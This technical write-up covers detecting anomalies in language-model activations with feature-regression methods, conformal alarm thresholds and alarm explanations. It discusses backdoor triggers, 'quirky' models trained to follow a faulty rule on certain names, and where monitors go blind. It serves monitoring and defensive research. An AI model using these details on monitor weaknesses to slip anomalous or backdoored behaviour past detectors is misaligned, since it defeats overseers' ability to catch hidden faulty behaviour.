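Nobody can pick the best layer for detecting unknown anomalies in advance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer some prompts correctly and others by a faulty rule, depending on a name in the prompt. The most accurate single layer for detection ranged from layer 10 to layer 31 in 32-layer models, and they could identify it only because they knew which prompts were anomalous.

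A middle layer is a reasonable place to start. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) found that texts from one domain shared the most strong features in the middle layers of a small language model, while the features in late layers depended more on the individual text. Adding one early and one late layer helps catch anomalies that the middle layer misses.

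### Which tokens to use

A 200-token prompt gives 200 vectors per layer. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used every token's vector except that of the beginning-of-text marker. In many language models, a few values at that position are far larger than any at later positions.

Scoring every token shows where in a prompt the anomaly occurs, but longer prompts are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If 0.1% of normal tokens exceed the threshold independently of one another, at least one token will exceed it in about 18% of normal 200-token prompts and about 86% of normal 2,000-token prompts.

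Averaging the token vectors gives one row per prompt but dilutes short anomalies. A change that affects only 5 of 200 tokens shifts the average by a fortieth of its size. Using only the last token's vector avoids the dilution, and attention lets that token draw on the whole prompt, but the vector also depends heavily on which token comes last. Shaheen and Mendelson tried both and found the average more stable. They wanted to detect requests outside a model's intended domain, which usually differ from normal requests throughout the text. For a short backdoor trigger or attack string, scoring tokens separately makes more sense.

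The engineer has to prepare new inputs the same way as the training rows. Error models fitted to activations averaged over tokens would treat many ordinary single tokens as anomalous, because averaging cancels much of the variation between tokens. Tokens from the same prompt are correlated, so they belong in the same cross-validation fold, and a thousand prompts of 200 tokens provide far fewer than 200,000 independent rows.

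### Which coordinates to use

The choice of coordinates affects the ranking because a linear detector scores only the relationships that exist between its columns.

| Coordinates | Relationships a linear predictor can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | Many | Single values seldom have a clear meaning |
| Principal components | None | Keeping only the largest ones discards directions with little variance |
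| Random projections | Many, but they depend on the random draw | No column has a meaning |
| SAE features | Mainly between features that are active together | The SAE loses part of the activation |

Raw values are the simplest option and lose no information. They are hard to interpret in the residual stream, where the network can spread a concept over many values. The neurons inside a layer, before their outputs enter the stream, may be easier to interpret. For each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, Luo and colleagues looked for the single best coordinate in Llama 8B, a language model from Meta. The average AUROC was 0.82 for these neurons, 0.77 for the residual stream and 0.76 for SAE features. These tests measured how well one coordinate represents a known concept, not how well it helps detect anomalies.

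Linear feature regression on principal components reduces to Mahalanobis distance, so the components are more useful for cutting the computation that nonlinear predictors need. Keeping 256 components of a 4,096-wide layer leaves 256 targets, each predicted from the other 255. Random projections also shrink the table of activations, and they keep linear relationships between its columns.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary. People can often attach a description to a feature, such as "terms related to business acquisitions". Evidence on whether SAE features improve detection is mixed. Johnston and colleagues found that, across data sets and layers, the accuracy of one SAE-based score had a correlation of 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Shaheen and Mendelson found that SAE features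 worked much better than raw activations, but their raw version recorded only which 32 values were strongest, not their sizes. This loses far more information from a dense vector than from a sparse one.

An SAE can also discard the anomaly. When Luo and colleagues replaced Llama 8B's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by about 0.20, so the SAE had lost information that the model uses. An engineer can add the size of the reconstruction error as another column in the table.

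### Predicting SAE features in two steps

Most SAE features are zero for most inputs, so a single bell curve describes them badly. FRaC could instead use two predictors per feature. A classifier estimates the probability *a* that the feature is active, given the other features. A regression then predicts the logarithm of its strength, *s*, using only the trusted inputs in which the feature is active. The surprisal is:

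−ln(1 − *a*) if the feature is inactive

−ln *a* − ln *p*(*s*) if it is active

Here *p*(*s*) is the density of the observed log-strength under the regression's error model. The entropy to subtract is the entropy of the on-off state plus the product of the log-strength's entropy and the share of inputs in which the feature is active.

Suppose a feature is active in 1% of trusted inputs. When it is active, its log-strength has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the regression's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. If both are normally distributed, the feature's entropy is 0.056 + 0.01 × 0.73 ≈ 0.063 nats. The table gives the feature's contribution to the score in five cases.

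| Predicted chance of being active | What happens | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Active, at the predicted strength | 0.16 |
| 60% | Active, at three times the predicted strength | 6.87 |
| 60% | Inactive | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | Active, at the predicted strength | 6.56 |
| 0.1% | Inactive | −0.06 |

An unexpected feature adds about as much to the anomaly score as an expected feature that is three times as strong as predicted. A detector that records only whether features are active would miss the unusually strong feature.

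Rare features are hard to fit because the regression has few examples of them. A feature that is active in 0.03% of 10,000 trusted inputs provides only three. The engineer can drop the strength term for such features and keep only the on-off term. Johnston and colleagues tested a similar but much simpler score that needs no predictors. It counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active in the trusted data.

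The two-step score is still only a proposal. Shaheen and Mendelson built a detector from on-off features and left their strengths to future work.

### What the predictors cost

Each residual-stream vector in Llama 8B has 4,096 values. Full FRaC with five folds trains six predictors for each value, or 24,576 in all, each with 4,095 inputs. For a single layer, this takes about seven hours at one second per predictor, or 17 days at one minute per predictor.

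Linear predictors avoid nearly all of this work, because inverting one covariance matrix gives every regression. The engineer computes the covariance matrix of the trusted activations, adds a constant λ to each diagonal entry and inverts the result to get *P*. If *x* is a new activation vector minus the trusted mean, the residual for value *i* is (*Px*)ᵢ/*P*ᵢᵢ, as before. This equals the residual from a *ridge regression*, a linear regression that penalizes the sum of the squared weights, using the same penalty λ for every target.

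Five-fold cross-validation then requires six matrix inversions instead of 24,576 training runs. The held-out residuals are still necessary because, with a penalty, 1/*P*ᵢᵢ no longer equals the variance of the prediction errors.

Computing *Px* takes 4,096², or about 16.8 million, multiplications per activation vector. Llama 8B needs roughly 8 billion per token, so monitoring every token adds about 0.2% to the computation for one layer and about 7% for all 32 layers. The matrix for one layer takes about 67 megabytes at four bytes per number.

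The penalty λ also affects which directions dominate the score. Suppose the columns are a random mixture of the original values, so that all are about equally predictable. A principal axis along which trusted activations have variance *v* then contributes to the average score in proportion to *v*/(*v* + λ)², which is largest for axes whose variance is close to λ. If λ is tiny, directions in which activations barely vary can dominate the score, even if they contain little but noise. If λ is very large, the score approaches plain distance from the mean. Choosing the λ with the smallest held-out errors requires no anomalies, but that λ may not be the best for detecting them.

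### Combining several layers

Karmacharya and colleagues average their scores over layers, as do Shaheen and Mendelson. Averaging works well if an anomaly slightly raises the score in every layer. But if the score rises by four standard deviations in one of 32 layers and does not change in the others, the average rises by only an eighth of a standard deviation.

Taking the highest layer score preserves a large change in one layer but also makes normal inputs look more anomalous. The highest of 32 independent, normally distributed scores is typically about two standard deviations above the mean. For either method, the engineer should first standardize each layer's scores on held-out trusted data. Otherwise the layer with the most variable scores will have the most influence.

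In tests by Karmacharya and colleagues, adding layers improved their own detector and a nearest-neighbour method but sometimes made a variant of Mahalanobis distance perform worse.

*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) instead describes training autoencoders on hidden layers and passing their features to a separate classifier. If the classifier learns from known attacks, it can give more weight to the layers where those attacks show up, but a new attack might affect other layers. An engineer without examples of attacks could compute a Mahalanobis distance on the 32 layer scores. This would catch an unusual pattern across layers even if no single score were extreme.

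### When small errors are misleading

A predictor may have tiny training errors because it has learned a real regularity of normal inputs, because it has memorized the training data, or because the network's architecture makes the prediction trivial. The errors alone do not distinguish these cases.

| Cause | Training errors | Held-out errors | Errors on nonsense inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regularity of normal inputs | Small | Small | Large |
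| Fewer samples than dimensions, no penalty | Zero | Large | Large |
| A relation forced by the architecture | Zero | Zero | Zero |

If the trusted set has 2,000 inputs, with one vector each, and the layer is 4,096 wide, each linear predictor has more weights than there are samples. Without a penalty, it can fit the training values exactly, even if the features are unrelated. An error model fitted to the training residuals would then have zero variance, so almost every new input would get an infinite score. Comparing each feature's held-out errors with that feature's standard deviation reveals this problem. If the errors are no smaller, the predictor has learned nothing useful.

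The simplest fix is a ridge penalty. Collecting more data also works, but unpenalized predictors need about 41,000 independent samples before their squared errors on new data are within about 11% of what unlimited data would give. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 samples could increase the errors, because they peak when the number of samples roughly equals the number of inputs to each predictor.

A third fix is to reduce the number of dimensions. For one of their scores, Johnston and colleagues kept only the directions in which the trusted activations vary. With 2,000 samples there are at most 1,999 such directions, so this step would remove about half of the squared length of a random shift in the activations. It would completely remove an anomaly that lay only in the other directions.

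*Layer normalization* can cause the other failure. It subtracts the mean of a vector's values from each of them, so the 4,096 centred values always add up to zero, and each one equals minus the sum of the other 4,095. Given enough data, an unpenalized linear predictor learns this relation, and its residual is then zero for every input, including attacks, corrupted images and random noise. Most networks then rescale each value by a learned factor, which changes the weights in the relation but does not remove it unless one of the factors is zero.

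Held-out errors are also zero, so the problem has to be checked for by scoring clearly abnormal inputs, such as random strings of tokens. If the residuals remain as small as rounding errors, the relation comes from the architecture. A harmless change in rounding, for example after the network moves to different hardware, could then look like an anomaly, as with the payments listed in both euros and dollars.

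The cleanest fix is to read the activations before normalization. If only the centred values are available, dropping one column works badly. If the values were independent before centring, the residual for each remaining value is half the difference between it and the dropped value, so one extreme value in the dropped column would shift all 4,095 residuals.

A ridge penalty works better if it is large enough. In the same example, a penalty equal to 1% of each value's variance restores the residuals to about 98% of the values, which is almost what independent values should give. A penalty of one millionth of the variance, which an engineer might add just to make the matrix invertible, restores them to only 0.4%.

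Other parts of a network can also force relations between values. In Llama, normalization makes the squares of a vector's values add up to an almost fixed total before the learned rescaling. A flexible predictor could use this to work out the size of a missing value, though not its sign. Llama doesn't centre its vectors, so the missing value isn't simply minus the sum of the others. Some layers use a matrix to expand 4,096 numbers into 16,384, which creates at least 12,288 exact linear relations between the outputs. These relations last until the network applies a nonlinear function.

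Some SAEs have the same problem. A *top-k* SAE, the type used by Karmacharya and colleagues and by Johnston and colleagues, keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero. If *k* is 32 and 31 of the other features are active, the feature a classifier is predicting must be active too, whatever the input. Giving each classifier only a random half of the other features largely prevents it from predicting by counting.

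### Other ways to predict activations

Several related designs replace FRaC's separate predictors with a model of how activations follow from one another or of how they are distributed.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| FRaC on raw activations | Proposed, with no published test known |
| Two-step prediction of SAE features | Proposed |
| Predicting a layer's SAE features from earlier layers | Built and tested as a detector |
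| Autoregressive network over the values of one vector | Proposed |
| Normalizing flow | Built and tested as a detector |
| Diffusion model | Built, but its use as a detector is only proposed |

Shaheen and Mendelson's detector predicts later activations from earlier ones. They built it for Google's Gemma 2 language models, using only texts from the permitted domain. At each layer, the detector averages the SAE features over the tokens, discards features common in text generally and records the ten strongest of the rest. During training, it counts how often each feature in one layer is followed by each feature in the next. It scores a new text by the average surprisal of all pairs of active features in adjacent layers.

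The counts need smoothing, as FRaC's confusion matrices do. Suppose the SAE has 16,384 features, the detector adds one to every count, and a feature was among the ten strongest in 500 training texts. A feature that followed it in all 500 texts gets a probability of 501/21,384, which is a surprisal of 3.8 nats, compared with 10.0 nats for a feature that never followed it. Without smoothing, the feature that always followed it would get a probability of one in ten, or 2.3 nats. Smoothing therefore removes much of what the detector has learned about rare features.

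Unlike FRaC, this detector predicts from one feature at a time rather than from combinations of features. Only active features contribute to its score, so the absence of an expected feature adds nothing directly. Shaheen and Mendelson also tried a recurrent neural network that predicts which features will be active in the next layer. This is closer to feature regression, but it was no more accurate than counting pairs.

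Predicting one layer's activations from another's can also produce the misleadingly small errors described above. A network computes each layer from the one before it, so a predictor with the same inputs and enough capacity could learn that computation, and its errors would then be small for anomalies too. Even a simple predictor can do well by copying its input, because most of the residual stream passes unchanged from one layer to the next. Predicting only what the layer adds prevents copying, and limiting the predictor's capacity makes it rely more on regularities of the trusted inputs.

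An *autoregressive* network would predict each value in a vector from the values before it, which gives the joint surprisal as described earlier. In the linear case, this also halves the number of multiplications. The idea has circulated informally, but apparently no one has published a test of it on hidden activations.

A *normalizing flow* learns a reversible transformation that turns activations into independent values with a simple, known distribution. Johnston and colleagues tested flows on Llama 3.1 8B, and their research group's report, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, gives more detail. The group reused existing flows, trained on activations from layers 23 and 29 of the original model, on versions fine-tuned for the experiment. Scoring inputs by the known distribution worked poorly. A Mahalanobis distance computed on the transformed activations, with the mean and covariance estimated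 from trusted data, gave almost the same results as one computed on the raw activations.

EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts shifted the transformed activations away from the distribution the flow was trained to produce, which would make even normal inputs look anomalous. Anyone who reuses a model of activations trained on general text should therefore refit at least its error model using the monitored network's activations on trusted inputs.

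Luo and colleagues trained a *diffusion model* on one billion activations from ordinary web text. They mixed each activation vector *z* with random noise *ε* to give (1 − *t*)*z* + *tε*, and trained the model to predict *ε* − *z* from the mixture. They used it mainly to correct activations that people had altered to steer a language model. They suggested that a high prediction loss might also flag unusual activations, but did not test this.

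For normally distributed activations, we can work out how such a detector would rank inputs. Let *c*ₖ be an activation's position along principal axis *k*, and *v*ₖ the variance of normal activations along it. Averaged over the noise, the loss of an ideal diffusion model is a constant plus a multiple of:

Σₖ *c*ₖ²/(*v*ₖ + λ)², with λ = *t*²/(1 − *t*)²

Ridge feature regression gives the same ranking when the columns are randomly mixed. The diffusion model would therefore also be weak at detecting extreme samples along directions in which normal activations already vary a lot, and any advantage over ridge regression would have to come from nonlinear structure.

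It would also need far more computation. Luo and colleagues' model for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so processing each random draw of noise takes about 200 times as many multiplications as running the linear detector. Averaging over ten draws at one layer would take about four times as much computation as running the language model.

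## Setting the alarm threshold and reading an alarm

A FRaC score has no natural cut-off. The same score can be routine on one dataset and highly unusual on another, because it depends on the number of features and how predictable they are. To turn scores into alarms, an engineer compares each new score with the scores of normal samples that the detector did not see in training.

### From scores to p-values

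The engineer sets aside some trusted samples as a *calibration set*, trains the predictors and error models on the rest, and scores the calibration set with the finished detector. If there are *n* calibration samples, the *conformal p-value* of a new input is:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration samples that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

With 999 calibration samples, an input that scores below exactly four of them has a p-value of 5/1,000 = 0.005. An input that scores above all of them has a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula with the direction reversed, because low scores indicate outliers in its set-up.

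If a normal input comes from the same distribution as the calibration samples, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, so an alarm at *p* ≤ 0.01 has a false positive rate of 1%. This rate stays the same even if the predictors are poor or the error models have the wrong shape, but the detector then catches fewer anomalies.

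But the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a deployed detector uses only one. With 999 samples and a target of 1%, the actual rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine out of ten calibration sets. With a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the actual rate is more than double the target for about one set in seven. Bates and colleagues warn that people with "unlucky" calibration sets can get systematically invalid results. They construct stricter p-values that are valid for the particular calibration set used, with a probability the user chooses, though using them sometimes detects fewer anomalies.

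If the engineer chooses a single threshold in advance, a simpler precaution is to raise an alarm only for scores above the fifth-highest calibration score, not the tenth-highest. The average false positive rate drops to 0.5%, and the engineer can be about 97% confident that the actual rate is below 1%.

### Thresholds beyond the calibration data

Hyndman and Frazier suggest a rule of thumb for estimating small tail probabilities directly from observed scores, which is that the number of samples times the threshold should be at least 10. A 1% threshold then needs at least 1,000 samples, and a 0.1% threshold needs at least 10,000. With these minimum sample sizes, the typical error is still about 30% of the estimated probability.

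With fewer samples, Hyndman and Frazier prefer to fit a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the highest scores and read the probability from it. They developed the method for the surprisal of a whole observation, but the curve needs only one number per sample, so an engineer could also fit it to FRaC's totals. Suppose 10% of calibration scores exceed 20 nats, and the fitted curve has a scale of 3 nats. Its shape parameter, ξ, sets how slowly the tail falls away:

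| Score | Estimated tail probability, ξ = 0 | Estimated tail probability, ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 nats | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 35 nats | 0.07% | 0.31% |

The two curves are hard to tell apart at 23 nats, where there are data, but differ more than fourfold at 35 nats, where there may be no data. Hyndman and Frazier note that the shape is harder to estimate when the tail is heavy, which makes extrapolation less reliable. The fitted curve also lacks the conformal guarantee.

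### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires new normal inputs to resemble the calibration set. Drift or too narrow a trusted set breaks this assumption. If a product launch doubles the share of normal inputs that score above the threshold, a nominal 1% false positive rate becomes 2%, and the p-values do not show the increase.

Reusing training samples for calibration also causes too many alarms, because the predictors make smaller errors on them than on new inputs. If the calibration samples are related, such as 200 tokens from each of five prompts, the threshold may reflect the peculiarities of those prompts, even though there are 1,000 scores.

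Anomalies in the calibration set usually have the opposite effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that they tend to score higher than normal samples, which raises the p-values of new inputs and reduces detection. Even a few anomalies can do this. If ten of the 999 calibration samples are anomalies that outscore every normal sample, a 1% threshold equals the lowest of their scores, so an input would have to score at least as high as one of these anomalies to raise an alarm.

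If the hidden anomalies instead score lower than normal samples, the false positive rate can exceed its target, but only slightly. FRaC could give such low scores to extreme inputs that keep their usual relationships. Even if 100 of the 999 calibration samples were anomalies with the lowest scores, the tenth-highest score would come from the remaining 899, and the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 1.1%. Contamination of the calibration set therefore mainly risks missed anomalies.

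### Why a good AUROC can mean few catches

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all false positive rates, including many too high for practical use. When anomalies are rare, only its performance at the lowest rates matters.

Suppose the scores of normal inputs and anomalies both follow bell curves with the same variance. An AUROC of *A* then means that the average anomaly scores √2 Φ⁻¹(*A*) standard deviations above the average normal input, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.85, the gap is about 1.47 standard deviations. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the average normal input, so most anomalies score below it. The table applies this to a million inputs that include 100 anomalies.

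| False positive rate | Share of anomalies caught | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 57 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 19% | 19 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 | 100 |

At a 1% false positive rate, reviewers would read about 500 false alarms for each anomaly they found. Raising the threshold improves this ratio but makes the detector miss most of the anomalies. The detector would need an AUROC of about 0.996 to catch half of the anomalies with 100 false alarms.

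Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly at low false positive rates. Suppose another detector scores 70% of anomalies above every normal input and cannot distinguish the other 30% from normal inputs. Its AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it catches 70% of anomalies, compared with 5% for the detector in the table. FRaC's totals need not follow a bell curve and may not fit either pattern, so a test should measure the share of anomalies caught at the false positive rate the operator plans to use.

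Teams often choose that rate based on how much time reviewers have. A team that gets a million inputs a day and can review 200 alarms needs a false positive rate of about 0.02%. By the rule of thumb above, setting the threshold for this rate directly requires about 50,000 calibration samples. At this rate, the detector in the table would catch about two of the 100 anomalies.

### Testing many inputs at once

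An operator may care less about the false positive rate than about the share of alarms that are false. The expected value of that share is the *false discovery rate*, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps below a chosen limit *q*. For *m* inputs, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values.

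With a million inputs and a limit of 10%, flagging 100 inputs requires the hundredth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.00001. A calibration set of 999 samples cannot produce a p-value that small. The procedure would flag nothing unless at least 10,000 inputs outscored every calibration sample, and only about 1,000 would do so in normal traffic. Reaching 0.00001 would require 99,999 calibration samples. More samples would not help the detector with an AUROC of 0.85, because so few of its anomalies score that high.

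Standard multiple-testing methods often assume that p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the problem with two calibration sets that give the same scores different p-values. If the calibration samples happen to score low, all new inputs look more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average.

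Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any anomalies, is less reliable. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples, a test meant to give false alarms on 5% of normal batches gives them on 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set. An operator who uses Fisher's test to screen all the requests from one account should raise the cut-off to correct for this.

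### What an alarm tells a reviewer

An alarm means that an input is statistically unusual, and someone still has to decide whether it matters. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) give the example of an employee who copies and prints unusually large amounts for a harmless reason. They also note that an analyst faced with thousands of features may fail to recognise a real anomaly that the detector has caught. If the detector catches 19 anomalies and the analyst recognises four in five, together they find about 15.

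FRaC's score is a sum with one term per feature, so a reviewer can sort the terms to see which values contributed most. This is much easier to act on than a total. For the fraudulent payment, the top entry might show that the detector assigned Paris time a 98% probability but the device reported Chicago time, which had a surprisal of 6.2 nats.

Some feature always has the largest term, even in an ordinary input, so a reviewer needs a baseline to judge it against. Among 1,000 independent features with normally distributed errors, the largest residual in an ordinary input is typically about 3.4 standard deviations. Showing the reviewer how large the top term usually is in calibration samples makes them less likely to read meaning into noise.

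### How blame spreads between features

The feature with the largest term is not always the one that went wrong, because a wrong value also distorts the predictions of other features that use it as an input. Suppose three features have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Each predictor multiplies the sum of the other two values by 0.474, and its errors have variance 0.147. In the sample (1, 1, 1), each prediction is about 0.95, so each residual is only about 0.05.

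If the third value changes to −1, its prediction is still 0.95, so its residual is −1.95 and its squared standardized residual is 25.7. The predictions for the first and second features fall to zero because the two inputs to each cancel out, which gives each a residual of 1 and a squared standardized residual of 6.8. Squared standardized residuals average 1 on normal inputs, so all three features look suspicious, although only one value changed.

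The anomalous feature is easier to identify when more features are related to it. The table shows the result of changing one feature's value from 1 to −1 when all the others are 1 and every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9.

| Number of features | Squared standardized residual of the changed feature | Same for each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 35.6 | 0.5 |

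With only two features, the anomaly is attributed equally to both, so you can't tell from the scores which value is wrong. With ten features, a single wrong value is easier to identify because the other nine are consistent with each other but not with it.

This kind of majority vote fails when several features go wrong together. In the sample (1, −1, −1), the first feature has a squared standardized residual of 25.7, even if a single fault reversed the other two and left the first correct. A fraudster who changes the location and time zone but not the billing address could make the genuine billing address look anomalous. The reviewer should therefore see the values that produced the prediction as well as the feature that deviated from it.

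Siddiqui and colleagues propose sequential explanations, which reveal features one at a time until the analyst can decide. They measure an explanation's quality by how many features this takes. One method for choosing the order repeatedly adds the feature that makes the revealed combination least probable. In (1, 1, −1), all three values are equally unusual alone, but the second step always completes a clashing pair, such as the first and third features, so the analyst sees the disagreement.

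Another method removes each feature in turn and checks how much more normal the remaining features look. For (1, 1, −1), the squared Mahalanobis distance is 26.8. Removing the third feature lowers it to 1.1, while removing either of the others lowers it only to 20. Both methods need probabilities for subsets of features, which FRaC's separate predictors do not supply directly. An engineer would have to fit a joint model or retrain the predictors without the removed feature.

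Siddiqui and colleagues compare such methods without recruiting people for every test. They train a classifier on labelled anomalies to simulate an analyst, then count how many features it needs to reach a set confidence level. The classifier only approximates a human analyst, because information overload does not affect it.

### Grouping surprising genes

Explanations that list individual features are hard to use when there are thousands of genes. CSAX, from Tufts University, ranks genes by their FRaC scores, which measure how unexpected each gene's activity is. It then applies *gene set enrichment analysis*, which tests whether the genes in a predefined set, such as those involved in one biological process, are concentrated near the top of the ranking. Researchers normally use this analysis to find groups of genes that are more or less active than usual.

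Grouping genes can reveal shifts too small to notice in any one gene, because many small shifts add up. Related genes tend to vary together, so grouping them helps less than it would if they were independent.

Normal samples also produce gene sets that look enriched, partly because a small training set never represents healthy people perfectly. Pietras and colleagues used 6,079 gene sets for most of their tests, so a 5% significance level would pick out about 300 by chance in every patient. To counter this, CSAX repeatedly draws a random subset of the training samples and reruns both FRaC and the enrichment analysis. A gene set that ranks highly because of two unusual healthy people should drop in rank whenever the subset omits them. Resampling cannot correct an error common to all the subsets, such as a bias that arises because all the healthy samples come from one hospital.

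*CSAX* (Noto, Majidi and colleagues, 2015) reports that the method helps identify anomalous samples and explain their biology. Later results from the same laboratory are less favourable for identification. Pietras and colleagues trained the detectors on two-thirds of the healthy samples in each of five disease data sets, tested them on the remaining healthy samples and all the patients, and averaged the AUROC over five random splits. They also tried a version of FRaC that used only the term for the patient's age.

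| Disease | FRaC | CSAX | FRaC's age term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.531 | 0.534 | 0.683 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.586 | 0.507 | 0.493 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.987 | 0.854 | 0.710 |
| Huntington's disease | 0.468 | 0.491 | 0.616 |
| Lung disease in preterm infants | 0.758 | 0.714 | 0.816 |

CSAX did not clearly beat FRaC on any of the five data sets and did noticeably worse on two or three, so grouping the genes did not improve detection here. The age term alone beat the full sum on three data sets, which shows how much the other terms can dilute a useful one. But Pietras and colleagues chose diseases in which age matters, and a detector can't rely on age being relevant to an unknown anomaly.

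AUROC does not measure whether an explanation is right. Pietras and colleagues made a more relevant check on aTEMPO, their age-prediction method. Among the preterm infants with lung disease, they found 123 gene sets that were highly anomalous in some patients but not in others. Of these, 53 were associated with disease severity, compared with about six expected by chance at the 5% level. The detector had not used severity, so this suggests its explanations reflected something real about the patients. However, many gene sets overlap, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the 53 associations were independent.

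### A counterpart for neurons and SAE features

A neural network version of CSAX would combine surprisals for individual neurons or SAE features into scores for meaningful groups. The results above come from gene expression, so they do not show that this would work in a neural network, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested it.

The groups are the hardest part to supply. Biologists have catalogued which genes take part in which processes, but no such catalogue exists for a newly trained network. An engineer could group SAE features by their written descriptions, by how often they are active together on trusted inputs, or by which features influence one another. Groups based on descriptions would be easiest for a reviewer to understand, but a wrong description would produce a convincing wrong explanation. The engineer should fix the groups before examining alarms, because groups built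 around one suspicious input would make that input look significant.

Chance findings may be easier to control than in medicine, because trusted prompts are much easier to collect than data from healthy patients. The engineer can score every group on a separate calibration set and compute a conformal p-value for each group in a new input. The calibration scores already reflect the usual correlations between the neurons in a group, so the calculation need not assume that they vary independently. With 500 groups, requiring a p-value of at most 0.01/500 = 0.00002 keeps the chance of flagging any group in a normal input to 1% on average. This takes at least 49,999 calibration prompts. It would still be worth refitting the detector on random subsets of the training prompts to check whether the same groups still rank highest.

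Testing the explanations would require anomalies with a known cause. Researchers could train a backdoor into a model, identify features that respond to its trigger, and check how often the group containing them ranks first. They could also set the flagged group's activations to their predicted values and rerun the rest of the network. If this removes the backdoored behaviour, and the same change to other groups of similar size does not, the flagged group probably helps cause the behaviour. If the behaviour persists, the group's activations may only reflect that the input is unusual.

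## Tests on unusual inputs and unusual behaviour

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of FRaC on a neural network's hidden activations. The forum post *Train autoregressive network on activations, if predictions too far, then send warning* proposes the general idea but reports no results. The available evidence comes from two other kinds of detector. Some are closely related to FRaC but were run on tabular data, including some tables made from network features. Others use hidden activations but don't predict one value from the others.

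### The nearest thing to a direct test

*uLEAD-TabPFN* comes closest to testing feature regression on a neural network's activations. It trains only on normal rows, predicts each coordinate of a row from the others, and ran on all 57 data sets in *ADBench*. Ten of those data sets were originally images or text, which the benchmark's designers turned into tables by feeding each item to a pretrained network and recording the features it computed. According to *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026), the networks were ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for images, and BERT and RoBERTa for text. On these ten tables, uLEAD-TabPFN in effect detects anomalies by predicting each activation from the others.

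The method predicts new coordinates, which a linear encoder computes from the original columns. Training adjusts the encoder so that, on normal data, each coordinate is easy to predict from the rest. A second objective requires the original columns to be recoverable from the coordinates, which stops the encoder from outputting constants. Principal components are uncorrelated, so they would leave a linear predictor with nothing to learn.

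uLEAD-TabPFN had the best average rank on the medium- and high-dimensional data sets. On the high-dimensional ones, its average AUROC was about 2.8% above that of the best of 26 other detectors. That average can mix network features with ordinary tables, so it doesn't establish an advantage on activations.

The anomalies in these tables are unusual inputs, and the network may process them normally. In the CIFAR-10 photographs, one class counts as normal and the other nine as anomalous. In the Amazon and IMDB reviews, the negative reviews are the anomalies. A network that has learned to recognise both cats and dogs processes a dog normally, even if the detector's training set contained only cats.

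Two other papers, *From Zero to Hero* (2026) and *MacrOData* (2026), include a baseline called TabPFN-OD that resembles FRaC more closely. It predicts randomly chosen features from the remaining ones, using normal rows, and averages the absolute errors. But it has no error models, so it doesn't discount unreliable predictors. On large data sets it also predicts at most 100 features. If two columns clashed in a BERT table with 768 columns, there would be only about a 24% chance that it predicted either of them. Both papers study outlier detection in tables, so their results are weak evidence about network activations.

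Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, hide random entries of a sample and score it by the average surprisal of the true values under a model trained on normal data. Their method had the best average rank against twelve other detectors on fourteen tables. They also tested it on four text collections, where it predicted hidden pieces of text.

In a synthetic example, anomalies differ from normal samples only in how their values relate to each other. Each normal sample has 40 binary values, all copies of one hidden bit, each with an 8% chance of error. In an anomaly, the value at one known position is usually the reverse of the hidden bit, though it is still 0 or 1 equally often. If the other values reveal the hidden bit, the reversed value has an average surprisal of 2.33 nats, compared with 0.28 for a normal one. If no other values are visible,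 both average 0.69 nats. FRaC would predict each value from the other 39, but it would add up all 40 surprisals, so the extra 2.05 nats would be only about half a standard deviation of the normal totals.

### Quirky language models

Johnston and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on hidden activations, using "quirky" language models. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned one of 16 "Bob-like" names. A typical question asks whether the named person thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the reply alone may not show whether the model used it.

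The trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts, which used four of the names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, which used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. A good detector had to accept new names and harder questions while flagging the prompts that triggered the faulty rule.

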